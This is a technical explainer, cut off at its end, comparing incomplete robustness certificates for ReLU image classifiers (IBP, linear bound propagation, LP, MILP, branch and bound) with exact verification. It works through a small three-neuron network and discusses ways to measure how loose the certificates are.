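# How loose are incomplete robustness certificates? Measuring them against exact verification

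## Robust accuracy, certificates and exact verification

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one score per class, for instance ten scores for the ten handwritten digits. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Most work on exact verification concerns one kind of classifier, the ReLU network, which Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines as a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x) to every number in the result, though the last layer usually omits the ReLU. Each of those numbers belongs to one neuron, which is active when it passes its number on unchanged and inactive when it outputs 0.

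When the set of active neurons is fixed, a ReLU network computes a linear function plus a constant. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the network as dividing the input space into flat-sided regions, with one such function in each region. One of Bollig's examples is a tiny network that computes the larger of two numbers as max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂. This formula reduces to x₁ where x₁ is larger and to x₂ everywhere else.

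Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image can make a network misclassify it. They found each change by searching for the one that most increased the network's error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, as the result of small but intentionally worst-case changes.

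A proof that a network withstands small changes to its input needs a definition of "small". The usual choice is a radius ε, which means an attacker may change every input coordinate, such as a pixel, by at most ε. The permitted inputs form a box, called an l-infinity ball, around the original image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common radius is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps of brightness between black and full intensity. The box is a convention that matches human perception only roughly. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), whose solver produced some of the first exact figures, list a better definition of "perceptually similar" among the open tasks in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. A proof about the box does not cover a rotated picture, or one with slightly larger changes.

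The margin at an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive exactly when the network classifies the input correctly. An image is robust at radius ε if the smallest margin anywhere in its box is positive. Verifying robustness is therefore a minimisation problem for each image, though finding the sign of the minimum is enough. Exact robust accuracy is the share of test images whose smallest margin is positive.

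### A limit from above and a limit from below

Measuring clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, takes one run of the network per image. Exact robust accuracy can't be measured this way, because it depends on the smallest margin anywhere in the box around each image. An image from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so its box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, which is too many to check, and the smallest margin may not be at a corner.

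An attack searches the box for a misclassified point, which takes little compute. The best-known attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the network's error and moves the image back into the box whenever a step leaves it. If the attack finds an adversarial example, the image is not robust, but if it finds none, the image may still have one that the search missed. Attack accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly after the search, is therefore an upper bound on exact robust accuracy.

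That limit has often been far too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two of them (all but one, with a version that needs slightly more computation), and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. AutoAttack then became the standard test, but it has also overestimated robustness. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, tested a defence that adds a "dummy" twin to every class and counts the twin as a correct answer. AutoAttack repeatedly pushed images into these twins, where they still counted as correct. An attack that avoided the twins cut the same network's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255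 from 58.61% to 29.52%.

A certificate works from the other side. A verifier computes a number that is guaranteed to be no greater than the smallest margin in the box. If that number is positive, the smallest margin is positive as well, and the image is provably robust against every attack, including those that nobody has invented yet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a particular verifier succeeds, and it means little unless one names the verifier. For one network, one test set and one radius, the four quantities always stand in this order:

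certified accuracy ≤ exact robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

An image with a valid proof is robust, and no attack within the box can make the network misclassify a robust image. An image that the network misclassifies without any perturbation is not robust, because the box includes the original image.

Tjeng and colleagues report all four figures for a small MNIST network at the very large radius of 0.4, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Of the 10,000 test images, the network classified 7,387 correctly without perturbation, and 6,078 survived PGD. The exact solver resolved every image and found 5,102 robust, so PGD had missed an adversarial example for 976 images. The best certificate that others had published for this network covered 3,751 images, which left 1,351 robust images uncertified.

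### Sound, incomplete, complete

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, list three possible answers from a verifier: true (the image is robust), false, and unknown. A verifier is sound if it never answers "true" for an image that is not robust. An incomplete verifier is a sound one that may answer "unknown" for an image that is robust. A complete verifier is also sound, and given enough time it returns either a proof or a counterexample for every image. (Szász and colleagues define completeness without requiring soundness. On their definition an attack that answers "true" whenever it comes back empty-handed is complete, though its "true" proves nothing.)

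A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time. As Tjeng and colleagues point out, a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, except that its user can get more answers by extending the limit. The yearly competition for these tools sets such limits, and a timeout and an "unknown" both earn zero points in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

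Incomplete verifiers are fast because they replace the network with something simpler that contains all its possible behaviour. Interval bound propagation, for example, tracks only a lower and an upper number for each neuron. The simplification makes the computed bound on the margin too low, and the size of this error is the verifier's looseness. If the smallest margin in some box is 0.8 and a loose verifier computes a bound of −0.3, the image is robust but the verifier returns "unknown". If the smallest margin is −0.2, every sound bound is −0.2 or lower, so none can be positive. Looseness can therefore cause missed proofs but never false ones. An "unknown" means either that the image is not robust or that the verifier is too loose to show that it is, as *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) notes in its survey of certified robustness.

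All this holds for a verifier's mathematics, but its code can still contain bugs. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks with 206 planted adversarial examples that ordinary attacks do not find, then checked which tools would still declare those images robust. They found bugs in three established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Such errors are hard to catch otherwise, because the true answer to a hard case is usually unknown. The 2026 competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. When two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample.

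Verifiers can also be wrong because they reason about a network in exact arithmetic, while real hardware rounds its numbers and the result can depend on the order of the additions. Szász and colleagues deliberately built networks that change their behaviour according to such details, and every verifier they tested failed to detect this. For an ordinary classifier, rounding presumably matters only where the smallest margin is very close to zero, so it would affect few images in a count of robust ones.

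### Why an exact answer is expensive

Deciding whether a box contains an adversarial example is NP-complete. A proposed example is quick to check, but no known method can find one in every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) published this result for ReLU networks in *Reluplex*, along with an early dedicated solver. Their proof had flaws, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*. They also showed that the problem is just as hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

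Exact verification is hard because each ReLU neuron can be either active or inactive. Fixing the state of every neuron makes the network linear, so finding the smallest margin under that choice is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Sälzer and Lange show that if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound, the problem can be solved in polynomial time however large the rest of the network is.

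Many neurons drop out of the count because the box is small enough that they stay in one state throughout it. One example is the network that computes the larger of two numbers, at the input (3, 2). With a radius of 0.25, the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so its neuron is active throughout the box and there is only one case to consider. With a radius of 1, the difference ranges from −1 to 3, so the neuron can be active or inactive, and a solver may have to consider both cases. Such neurons are called unstable, and they slow the solver down.

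One of the MNIST networks tested by Tjeng and colleagues has 4,804 ReLU neurons, of which an average of 121 per image were possibly unstable at radius 0.1. That allows 2¹²¹ combinations of active and inactive neurons, but their solver explored fewer than two branches per image on average and needed 3.5 seconds, because good bounds rule out nearly all combinations at once. A network with the same architecture but different training had 546 unstable neurons and took 136 seconds per image. So neither the worst case nor network size alone is a good guide to how long it takes to verify a particular network. Large networks with many unstable neurons remain out of reach. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, still describe hard cases as often infeasible within a reasonable computing budget.

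According to the survey by Li and colleagues, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of an image's true robust radius on every network. Theory therefore gives no general limit on how loose a fast verifier's certificates can be, so their looseness on actual networks has to be measured.

### Three ways to train a network

How much a verifier misses depends heavily on how the network came about. Normal training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on the training images as they are. Adversarial training reduces the error on adversarial examples that an attack, usually PGD, finds along the way. Certified training reduces a verifier's bound on the worst error in the box. Ideally both of the latter would minimise the true worst-case error, but computing that at every step would cost far too much. Adversarial training therefore works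 with an estimate that is too low, since an attack may miss the worst point, while certified training in its basic form works with one that is too high. (Several recent methods mix the two.)

In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with normal, adversarial and interval-bound training, and tested robustness at radius 2/255. Normal training gave a clean accuracy of 91.27%. Adversarial training gave a clean accuracy of 88.67% and an accuracy under attack of 72.41%. A strong branch-and-bound verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, failed to prove the adversarially trained network robust on any of the first ten images, so its certified accuracy was roughly zero. Ten images are too few for a reliable estimate, but certified accuracy would probably have been low on a larger sample too. Interval-bound training gave a clean accuracy of 67.49%. The verifier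 certified 55.99% of images for that network, and its accuracy under attack was 56.10%.

The second network's exact robust accuracy is thus known to within about a tenth of a percentage point, while the first network's could be anywhere from nearly zero to 72%. The first network may well be more robust, but nobody can currently show it.

Suppose a fast, incomplete verifier certifies 40% of a network's test images. The remaining 60% includes images the network misclassifies even without a perturbation, images with an adversarial example in the perturbation box, and robust images the verifier failed to prove. We can't tell from the certificates alone how much of that 60% is vulnerable.

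## One small network bounded four ways

How much a verifier misses depends on how it simplifies the network. A network with two inputs and three ReLU neurons is small enough to work through by hand, and the common verifiers already disagree about it. The unperturbed input is (0, 0), and both inputs, x₁ and x₂, may change by up to ε, so each lies between −ε and ε. The neurons and the margin are

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), g = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5)

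margin = 2 − a − b + g

This network could be a two-class classifier in which the correct class scores 2 + g and the other class scores a + b. At (0, 0) all three neurons output 0 and the margin is 2. At ε = 1 the smallest margin in the box is 0.5, so the input is robust. Interval bound propagation (IBP), linear bound propagation and the linear-programming (LP) certificate give lower bounds of −2, −1 and −0.5 on that margin, so all three return "unknown".

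Let z be the input to a ReLU, so neuron a has z = x₁ + x₂, and let l and u be lower and upper bounds on z over the box. A verifier can replace a ReLU with a linear function without losing precision unless the neuron is unstable, meaning l is negative and u is positive. For a and b, z runs from −2ε to 2ε, so both are unstable at every radius. For g, z runs from −0.5 − ε to −0.5 + ε, so g stays inactive until ε passes 0.5. The formulas below assume that ε is at least 0.5.

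### Interval bound propagation

IBP pushes a box through the network, one layer at a time. It describes the range of each number by a centre μ and a radius r. For a layer with weights W and constants c, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the rule

μ → Wμ + c, r → |W| r

where |W| is the matrix W with its minus signs removed. The centre goes through the layer like any ordinary input. The radius needs absolute values because, in the worst case, every incoming number moves in whichever direction pushes the result furthest. The ReLU comes next, and it is easier: its output never falls when its input rises, so the new bounds are simply ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary runs of the network.

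In the worked network the centres of the three ReLU inputs are 0, 0 and −0.5, and the radii are 2ε, 2ε and ε. After the ReLUs, a and b each lie between 0 and 2ε, and g lies between 0 and ε − 0.5. The margin is smallest when a and b are as large as possible and g is as small as possible:

margin ≥ 2 − 2ε − 2ε + 0 = 2 − 4ε

At ε = 1 that is −2.

These extremes cannot occur together. The neuron a reaches 2ε only at the corner (ε, ε), b reaches it only at (ε, −ε), and g is 0 only where x₁ is at most 0.5. IBP stores a separate range for every neuron and doesn't record that the neurons share their inputs. As Tjeng and colleagues point out, interval bounds are exact for the inputs to the first layer of ReLUs, because the network's inputs vary independently of one another. IBP loses precision when it combines the ranges. Plotted against each other, the ReLU inputs of a and b fill a diamond with its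 corners on the axes, and IBP replaces it with the enclosing square, which has twice the area. The bound 2 − 4ε comes from a corner of that square where x₁ would have to equal 2ε.

A verifier can tighten the margin bound with little extra computation by subtracting the last layer's weights first and bounding the difference directly, instead of bounding each class's score and then subtracting. Suppose the same margin came from a correct-class score of 2 + g + a and a rival score of 2a + b. Bounded separately, the correct-class score is at least 2 and the rival score is at most 6ε, so the margin is at least 2 − 6ε. If the verifier subtracts first, one a cancels and the bound is 2 − 4ε again. Gowal and colleagues therefore subtract the weights first. With ten classes, the verifier must show that all nine margins are positive.

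### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines in z. The tightest upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and the well-known methods differ mainly in how they choose α. Fast-Lin, from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), uses u/(u − l), so the lower line runs parallel to the upper one. CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. DeepPoly, from *An abstract domain for certifying neural networks* (2019), also picks either 0 or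 1.

The verifier then works backwards from the margin. Neurons with a negative weight pull the margin down, so it replaces them with their upper lines, and it replaces neurons with a positive weight with their lower lines. For a and b, with l = −2ε and u = 2ε, the upper lines are

a ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + ε, b ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε

x₂ cancels in the sum, so a + b ≤ x₁ + 2ε. This cancellation lets linear bounds limit the sum to 3ε, compared with 4ε under IBP.

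For g, u is ε − 0.5 and |l| is ε + 0.5, so CROWN's rule gives slope 0 and the lower bound is g ≥ 0. That leaves

margin ≥ 2 − 2ε − x₁ ≥ 2 − 3ε

or −1 at ε = 1. The last step is the minimum of a linear function over a box, which needs no search. It equals the value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, here 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In a deeper network the verifier repeats the replacement for each layer of ReLUs until only the network's inputs remain.

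Interval bounds can be tighter than linear bounds in some respects. The input to the ReLU that outputs a has u = |l|, so CROWN uses a lower line of slope 1 for a. If bounding the margin required a lower bound on a, this line would give only a ≥ −2ε, whereas IBP would give a ≥ 0.

### A poor guess for one slope

CROWN's rule chooses a poor lower line for g. At ε = 1 the ReLU input of g runs from −1.5 to 0.5, so the neuron is inactive over most of its range and slope 0 leaves the smallest area. But the bound on the margin is lowest at x₁ = 1, where g is largest. There g is 0.5 and the line gives 0. The area rule considers each neuron separately and ignores where in the box the bound on the margin is lowest.

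Fast-Lin, the older method, does slightly better here. Its slope for g at ε = 1 is 0.5/2 = 0.25, which gives a bound of −0.875. This is contrary to the usual order. In their survey, Li and colleagues rank the relaxations from loosest to tightest as interval bounds, zonotopes (which, like Fast-Lin, use parallel lines), bounds with a free lower slope, and the LP, provided that all of them use the same l and u. The usual order does hold in typical cases. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN certified an average radius of 0.00169, 26% larger than Fast-Lin's 0.00134.

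Nothing forces a verifier to choose the slope by a fixed rule. For any α between 0 and 1, the same derivation gives

margin ≥ 2 − 3ε + α(ε − 0.5)

When ε exceeds 0.5, the bound rises with α, so the best slope is 1 and the bound becomes 1.5 − 2ε. At ε = 1, this raises the bound from −1 to −0.5.

With thousands of unstable neurons, the best slopes can't be found by inspection, but a computer can search for them. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treat every lower slope as an adjustable parameter and improve the final bound by gradient steps, clipping each slope to the range from 0 to 1. This method is now called α-CROWN. In the worked network at ε = 1, the gradient with respect to α is 0.5. Starting from CROWN's slope of 0, two steps of length 1 move α to 0.5 and then to 1, and the bound rises from −1 to −0.75 to −0.5. Any slopes within the range give a valid bound, so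 the search can stop at any point without risking a false proof. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) reports that each step requires one full backward pass through the network.

### The triangle and the linear program

The lower lines of slope 0 and slope 1 are both valid, so a verifier can simply impose both at once. Writing y for the ReLU's output, this gives three constraints:

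y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The three constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), whose area is u|l|/2. No smaller convex region contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. Ehlers (2017) used this triangle in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* to approximate a whole network by linear constraints. The LP certificate is the smallest margin a linear program finds when x₁, x₂, a, b and g may take any values inside the box and the triangles.

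For the worked network, the LP's minimum margin is 1.5 − 2ε. The bound with slope 1 shows that no feasible point has a smaller margin, because the LP includes the constraint g ≥ x₁ − 0.5 that this bound uses. The point x₁ = ε, x₂ = 0, a = b = 1.5ε, g = ε − 0.5 satisfies every constraint and has exactly this margin. At ε = 1, this point is x = (1, 0) with a = b = 1.5 and g = 0.5, and its margin is −0.5.

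The optimised slope recovered the LP value because optimising the slopes solves the LP's dual problem. A line αz is a weighted average of the triangle's two lower sides, with weight α on y ≥ z and 1 − α on y ≥ 0, so choosing the best slopes means choosing the best weights for the LP's constraints. According to Xu and colleagues, optimal slopes give the same bound as the LP as long as both use the same l and u. Gradient steps may stop short of the optimum, but they run on graphics processors and can be ten to a hundred times faster than an LP solver.

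Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that no method relaxing each layer separately can give a tighter bound than the LP.

### What the triangle cannot rule out

At the point x = (1, 0), the real network has a = 1 and b = 1, so its margin is 0.5. The LP could set both neurons to 1.5 because a triangle contains averages of points on the ReLU's graph. For a, the value 1.5 at z = 1 is an average of two points on the graph, with weight ¾ on z = 2, where a = 2, and weight ¼ on z = −2, where a = 0. The first point occurs only at x = (1, 1) and the second only at (−1, −1), so the average input is (0.5, 0.5). The same calculation for b mixes (1, −1) with (−1, 1) and gives an average input of (0.5, −0.5). The two neurons' values therefore come from different mixtures of inputs, and neither mixture averages to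 (1, 0). The LP allows this because it constrains only the average of x₁ + x₂ in the first mixture and of x₁ − x₂ in the second, and both equal 1, as they do at (1, 0).

Part of this loss arises within a single neuron. Tjeng and colleagues observe that the triangle is the tightest relaxation only if nothing is known about z except its range. Here z is also known to be a sum of two inputs with known ranges, which gives the extra constraint a ≤ ε + x₂ for the neuron a. This holds when a is active because x₁ is at most ε, and when a is inactive because ε + x₂ is never negative. Similarly, b ≤ ε − x₂. Together these constraints give a + b ≤ 2ε, which improves the bound on the margin to 2 − 2ε, or 0 at ε = 1. This is halfway from the LP value to the true margin, but it does not prove robustness. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops tighter constraints for single neurons along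 these lines.

The other half of the loss comes from treating a and b separately. Considered together, they satisfy

a + b ≤ x₁ + ε

If both are active, the sum is 2x₁, which is at most x₁ + ε because x₁ is at most ε. If only one is active, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, and both are at most x₁ + ε. If neither is active, the sum is 0, which is at most x₁ + ε because x₁ is at least −ε. With this inequality and g ≥ x₁ − 0.5, the margin is at least 2 − x₁ − ε + x₁ − 0.5 = 1.5 − ε, which is the exact answer. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) surveys multi-neuron relaxations, which derive joint constraints of this kind for small groups of ReLUs. Finding the right inequality was easy with three neurons, but a real network has very many possible groups.

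### A yes/no variable for each unstable neuron

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) keeps the ReLU exact. For every unstable neuron, Tjeng and colleagues introduce a variable t that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive, and they impose

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·t, y ≤ z − l(1 − t), t ∈ {0, 1}

When t = 0, the first and third constraints force y to 0. When t = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. In both cases the remaining constraints have no effect. No other output is possible, so the smallest margin under these constraints is the true smallest margin.

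If t may be any number between 0 and 1, this formulation gives the triangle. The third constraint then says that t is at least y/u. Substituting that into the fourth, and remembering that l is negative, gives y ≤ z − l + l·y/u. Solved for y, this is the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l). A MILP solver starts with this relaxed problem, so its first result for the worked network at ε = 1 is the LP value of −0.5, with t = 0.75 for both a and b. The 0.75 is the weight ¾ from the averages above. In a real ReLU, t must be 0 or 1, so the solver has to check both cases.

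Three neurons allow eight cases, and one of them is impossible, because a and b are both inactive only where x₁ is at most 0, while g is active only where x₁ is at least 0.5. The other seven are quick to check at ε = 1:

- With a and b both active, the margin is 2 − 2x₁ + g. It falls as x₁ grows, since g rises only half as fast as the rest falls, and reaches 0.5 at x₁ = 1.
- With only a active, the margin is 2 − x₁ − x₂ + g. Its minimum is again 0.5, for instance at (1, 1).
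- With only b active, the situation is the mirror image, and the minimum is 0.5.
- With neither active, the margin is 2.

For a general radius of at least 0.5 the same calculation gives 1.5 − ε.

| Verifier | Lower bound on the margin | ε = 0.6 | ε = 0.7 | ε = 1 | Proves robustness for ε below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2 − 4ε | −0.4 | −0.8 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Linear bounds with CROWN's slopes | 2 − 3ε | 0.2 | −0.1 | −1 | 0.67 |
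| LP certificate | 1.5 − 2ε | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| MILP (exact) | 1.5 − ε | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The input is robust at all three radii in the table, but fewer verifiers can prove it as the radius grows. At 0.6 only IBP fails, at 0.7 only the LP and the exact solver succeed, and from 0.75 up to 1.5 only the exact solver succeeds. The LP's certified radius is only 0.25 larger than IBP's, and the true radius is still twice the LP's.

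### Splitting on signs

A solver seldom has to solve every case exactly, because a proof needs only a positive bound for each. Branch and bound therefore first computes a quick bound for the whole box. If that bound is not positive, it picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into one part where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive, and bounds each part.

For the worked network at ε = 1, the LP bound on the whole box is −0.5, so the solver splits, say, on a. Where a is inactive, the LP bound is 0.25 and that part is finished. Where a is active, the bound is still −0.5, so the solver splits that part on b. Both resulting parts have an LP bound of 0.5, which completes the proof after five linear programs, without splitting on the neuron g. Finding the exact minimum requires one more split, on b in the part where a is inactive. The four final parts then have bounds of 0.5, 0.5,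 0.5 and 2, and the smallest is the true minimum.

The best slope changes between parts. For the whole box it was 1, but where a is inactive the best slope for g is 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.25. CROWN can choose only 0 or 1, which give bounds of 0 and −0.5, and neither would have finished this part without another split. The verifier therefore has to optimise the slopes again after each split.

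Splitting makes a verifier complete if its bounds use the condition that defines each part, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. A linear program includes this condition, but plain linear bound propagation only replaces the split ReLU by 0 or by z and minimises over the whole box again. Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with such bounds can remain undecided even after it has split every neuron, because it cannot recognise parts that contain no inputs. In the worked network, no input makes a and b inactive and g active. The margin in that case would be 1.5 + x₁, and linear bounds still return its minimum over the whole box, which is 0.5 at ε = 1. This value is positive, so the case is still verified, but in another network it could be negative, and no further split would remove it. Xu and colleagues therefore call an LP solver for the parts that the fast bounds cannot decide.

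Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to do without the LP solver. Where a is inactive, x₁ + x₂ is at most 0, so adding β(x₁ + x₂) to the margin, with β at least 0, can only lower it. The minimum of the altered expression is still a valid lower bound, and the verifier can tune β by gradient steps together with the slopes. For a neuron that is active, it subtracts the term instead. In the impossible case, take the same β for a and b and the value 2β + 1 for g:

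1.5 + x₁ + β(x₁ + x₂) + β(x₁ − x₂) − (2β + 1)(x₁ − 0.5) = 2 + β

The bound no longer depends on either input, and it grows without limit as β grows. No input can have an infinitely large margin, so the case must be empty.

On complete verification benchmarks, Wang and colleagues' method was up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with LP solvers. It also works as an incomplete verifier, because the smallest bound over all parts, finished or unfinished, is valid even if the method stops early. The tool α,β-CROWN combines the two sets of parameters. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the tool as trying α-CROWN first and, only if those bounds are too loose, splitting the problem and evaluating thousands of parts in parallel.

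### Where l and u come from in a deeper network

The worked network has a single layer of ReLUs, so the exact values of l and u were easy to compute. In a second layer, z depends on the outputs of the first, and finding its exact range is itself a verification problem. Suppose that 2 − a − b + g were the input of another ReLU instead of the margin. At ε = 1 this ReLU would always be active, because its input never falls below 0.5. All three incomplete methods would give it a negative l, classify it as unstable, and apply a triangle relaxation to a neuron that behaves linearly. Loose bounds on one layer therefore loosen the relaxation of the next.

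Verifiers differ in how much computation they use to find l and u. IBP uses very little. CROWN treats each neuron in turn as if it were the network's output and runs linear bounds back to the input, so its computation grows with the square of the number of layers. Zhang and colleagues give it as proportional to m²n³ for m layers of n neurons. Their implementation still took only about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. Ehlers solves two linear programs per neuron, for the smallest and largest values of z, then rebuilds the triangles with the new bounds, and can repeat the process.

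Tjeng and colleagues apply the bounding methods from fastest to slowest. They start with interval bounds and use the LP only for neurons that still appear unstable, since better bounds on a stable neuron would change nothing. The MILP constraints describe the ReLU correctly for any valid l and u, so loose bounds keep the result exact but make the solver much slower. On the MNIST network that their solver verified in 3.5 seconds per image, they replaced each pair of bounds with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and u. The average time rose to about 4,600 seconds, and 3% of the images timed out.

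These choices also affect what "the LP certificate" means, because its value depends on the l and u used in the triangles. An ordinary LP keeps l and u fixed, since treating them as variables would make the problem non-linear. Linear bounds with optimised slopes can tighten them during optimisation. A slope in an early layer affects the bounds on later neurons as well as the final bound, so gradient steps can shrink the triangles. In an example that Xu and colleagues plot, the optimised bound starts far below the LP value, soon exceeds it, and ends slightly below the value of a second LP built from the improved l and u.

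## Ways to express the gap, and how exact the reference is

At radius 1, the network in the worked example has a smallest margin of 0.5, but IBP can guarantee only that the margin is at least −2. Researchers express this gap in at least four ways, and a verifier that looks poor by one can look fine by another. All four compare the verifier with the true answer, which has to come from an exact solver. Exact solvers sometimes run out of time and usually round their numbers.

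### Accuracy points and radii

The gap in accuracy points is exact robust accuracy minus the certified accuracy of a named verifier, for one network, one test set and one radius. It needs only a yes or no for each image. A gap of 20 points means the verifier fails to certify 20 robust images in every 100 test images. The gap doesn't show how many images are robust. On 100 test images, a verifier that certifies 75 of 95 robust images misses about a fifth of them, and one that certifies 5 of 25 misses four fifths, yet both have a gap of 20 points.

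The radius ratio compares distances instead. Tjeng and colleagues define the minimum adversarial distortion of an image as the distance to its closest adversarial example. The certified radius is the largest radius at which a verifier succeeds, and the ratio is this radius divided by the minimum distortion, a number between 0 and 1. The input (0, 0) of the worked network has a minimum distortion of 1.5, so the ratio is 0.33 for IBP, 0.44 for linear bounds with CROWN's slopes and 0.5 for the LP. A user can find the certified radius by running the verifier in a binary search over radii. An exact solver can find the minimum distortion the same way, or it can minimise the distance directly, with misclassification as a constraint.

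The main advantage of this ratio is that it doesn't require choosing a test radius. However, it takes more computation, and published versions differ. When Tjeng and colleagues compare verifiers by radius, they use the distance to the nearest image that the network assigns to one chosen wrong class. With ten classes, the plain distortion, which allows any wrong class, is the smallest of nine such distances. Averages can also differ, because dividing the mean certified radius by the mean distortion gives more weight to images far from any adversarial example than averaging the individual ratios does.

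The two measures are connected, because an image adds to the accuracy gap at radius ε exactly when ε lies between its certified radius and its distortion. If a verifier's ratio is 0.5 for every image, its certified accuracy at ε equals the exact robust accuracy at 2ε. Suppose also that the classifier makes no errors on unaltered images and that their distortions are spread evenly from 0 to 0.2. At radius 0.02, 90% of the images are robust and the verifier certifies 80%. It certifies none at 0.1, where 50% are robust, or at 0.18, where 10% are. The gap goes from 10 points to 50 and back to 10, although the verifier is equally loose throughout. So a small gap may come from a tight verifier, or from a radius at which nearly all images are robust or nearly none are.

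### Slack in the margin

The slack of a bound is the true smallest margin minus the bound. In the worked network at radius 1, IBP's slack is 2.5. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives another small example, with a smallest margin of 0.3 and an IBP bound of −0.6. The slack there is only 0.9, but IBP still cannot prove robustness because its bound is negative.

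Slack prevents certification only when the true margin is positive and the slack is at least as large as the margin. Suppose the smallest margin is 5 for half the images in a test set and 0.1 for the other half. A verifier with a slack of 4 on the first half and none on the second certifies every image, with an average slack of 2. A verifier with a slack of 0.2 on every image certifies only the first half, although its average slack is a tenth as large.

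Slack also has no natural unit. Multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by ten multiplies every score and the slack by ten, but leaves the classifications and certificates unchanged. Comparing slack between two networks therefore means little unless someone rescales the scores first. Slack also takes more computation to measure than a yes or no, because the exact solver has to find the minimum and can't stop once it knows the sign. In the worked network, finding the minimum took one more split than the proof. The unit problem doesn't affect developers who compare two relaxations on the same network and the same images. For them, slack is probably the most sensitive measure, since it shows improvements too small to change any verdict.

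### Propagation tightness

Mao and colleagues define propagation tightness as the width of the smallest box that contains the network's true outputs, divided by the width of the box that IBP computes. It equals 1 when IBP is exact and approaches 0 when the IBP box is many times too wide. Rescaling the scores changes both widths equally and leaves the ratio alone. (Earlier work used "tightness" for the width of the IBP box itself, which does grow with the weights.)

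In a network without ReLUs, both widths have simple formulas. For two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, and inputs that each vary by ε, the half-widths of the output boxes are

true box: |W₂W₁| ε, IBP box: |W₂| |W₁| ε

where ε stands for a column of equal entries and the bars remove minus signs. The true box multiplies the matrices before removing the signs, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. IBP removes the signs first. If a and b in the worked network were plain sums, without ReLUs, and g were absent, the output would be 2 − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂), or 2 − 2x₁. The contributions of x₂ cancel and the true half-width is 2ε. IBP adds up the sizes of all four contributions and gets 4ε, so the tightness is 0.5.

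With ReLUs, the true box requires an exact solver for both ends of every output. Mao and colleagues therefore use a local version. They fix each neuron in the state it has at the unperturbed image, delete the inactive neurons and apply the formulas for linear networks to the rest. The result is the ratio of the rates at which the two boxes start to grow as ε rises from 0. For the margin of the worked network, it depends on the input:

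- At (0.3, 0.1), a and b are active and g is inactive. The tightness is 0.5, as in the linear example.
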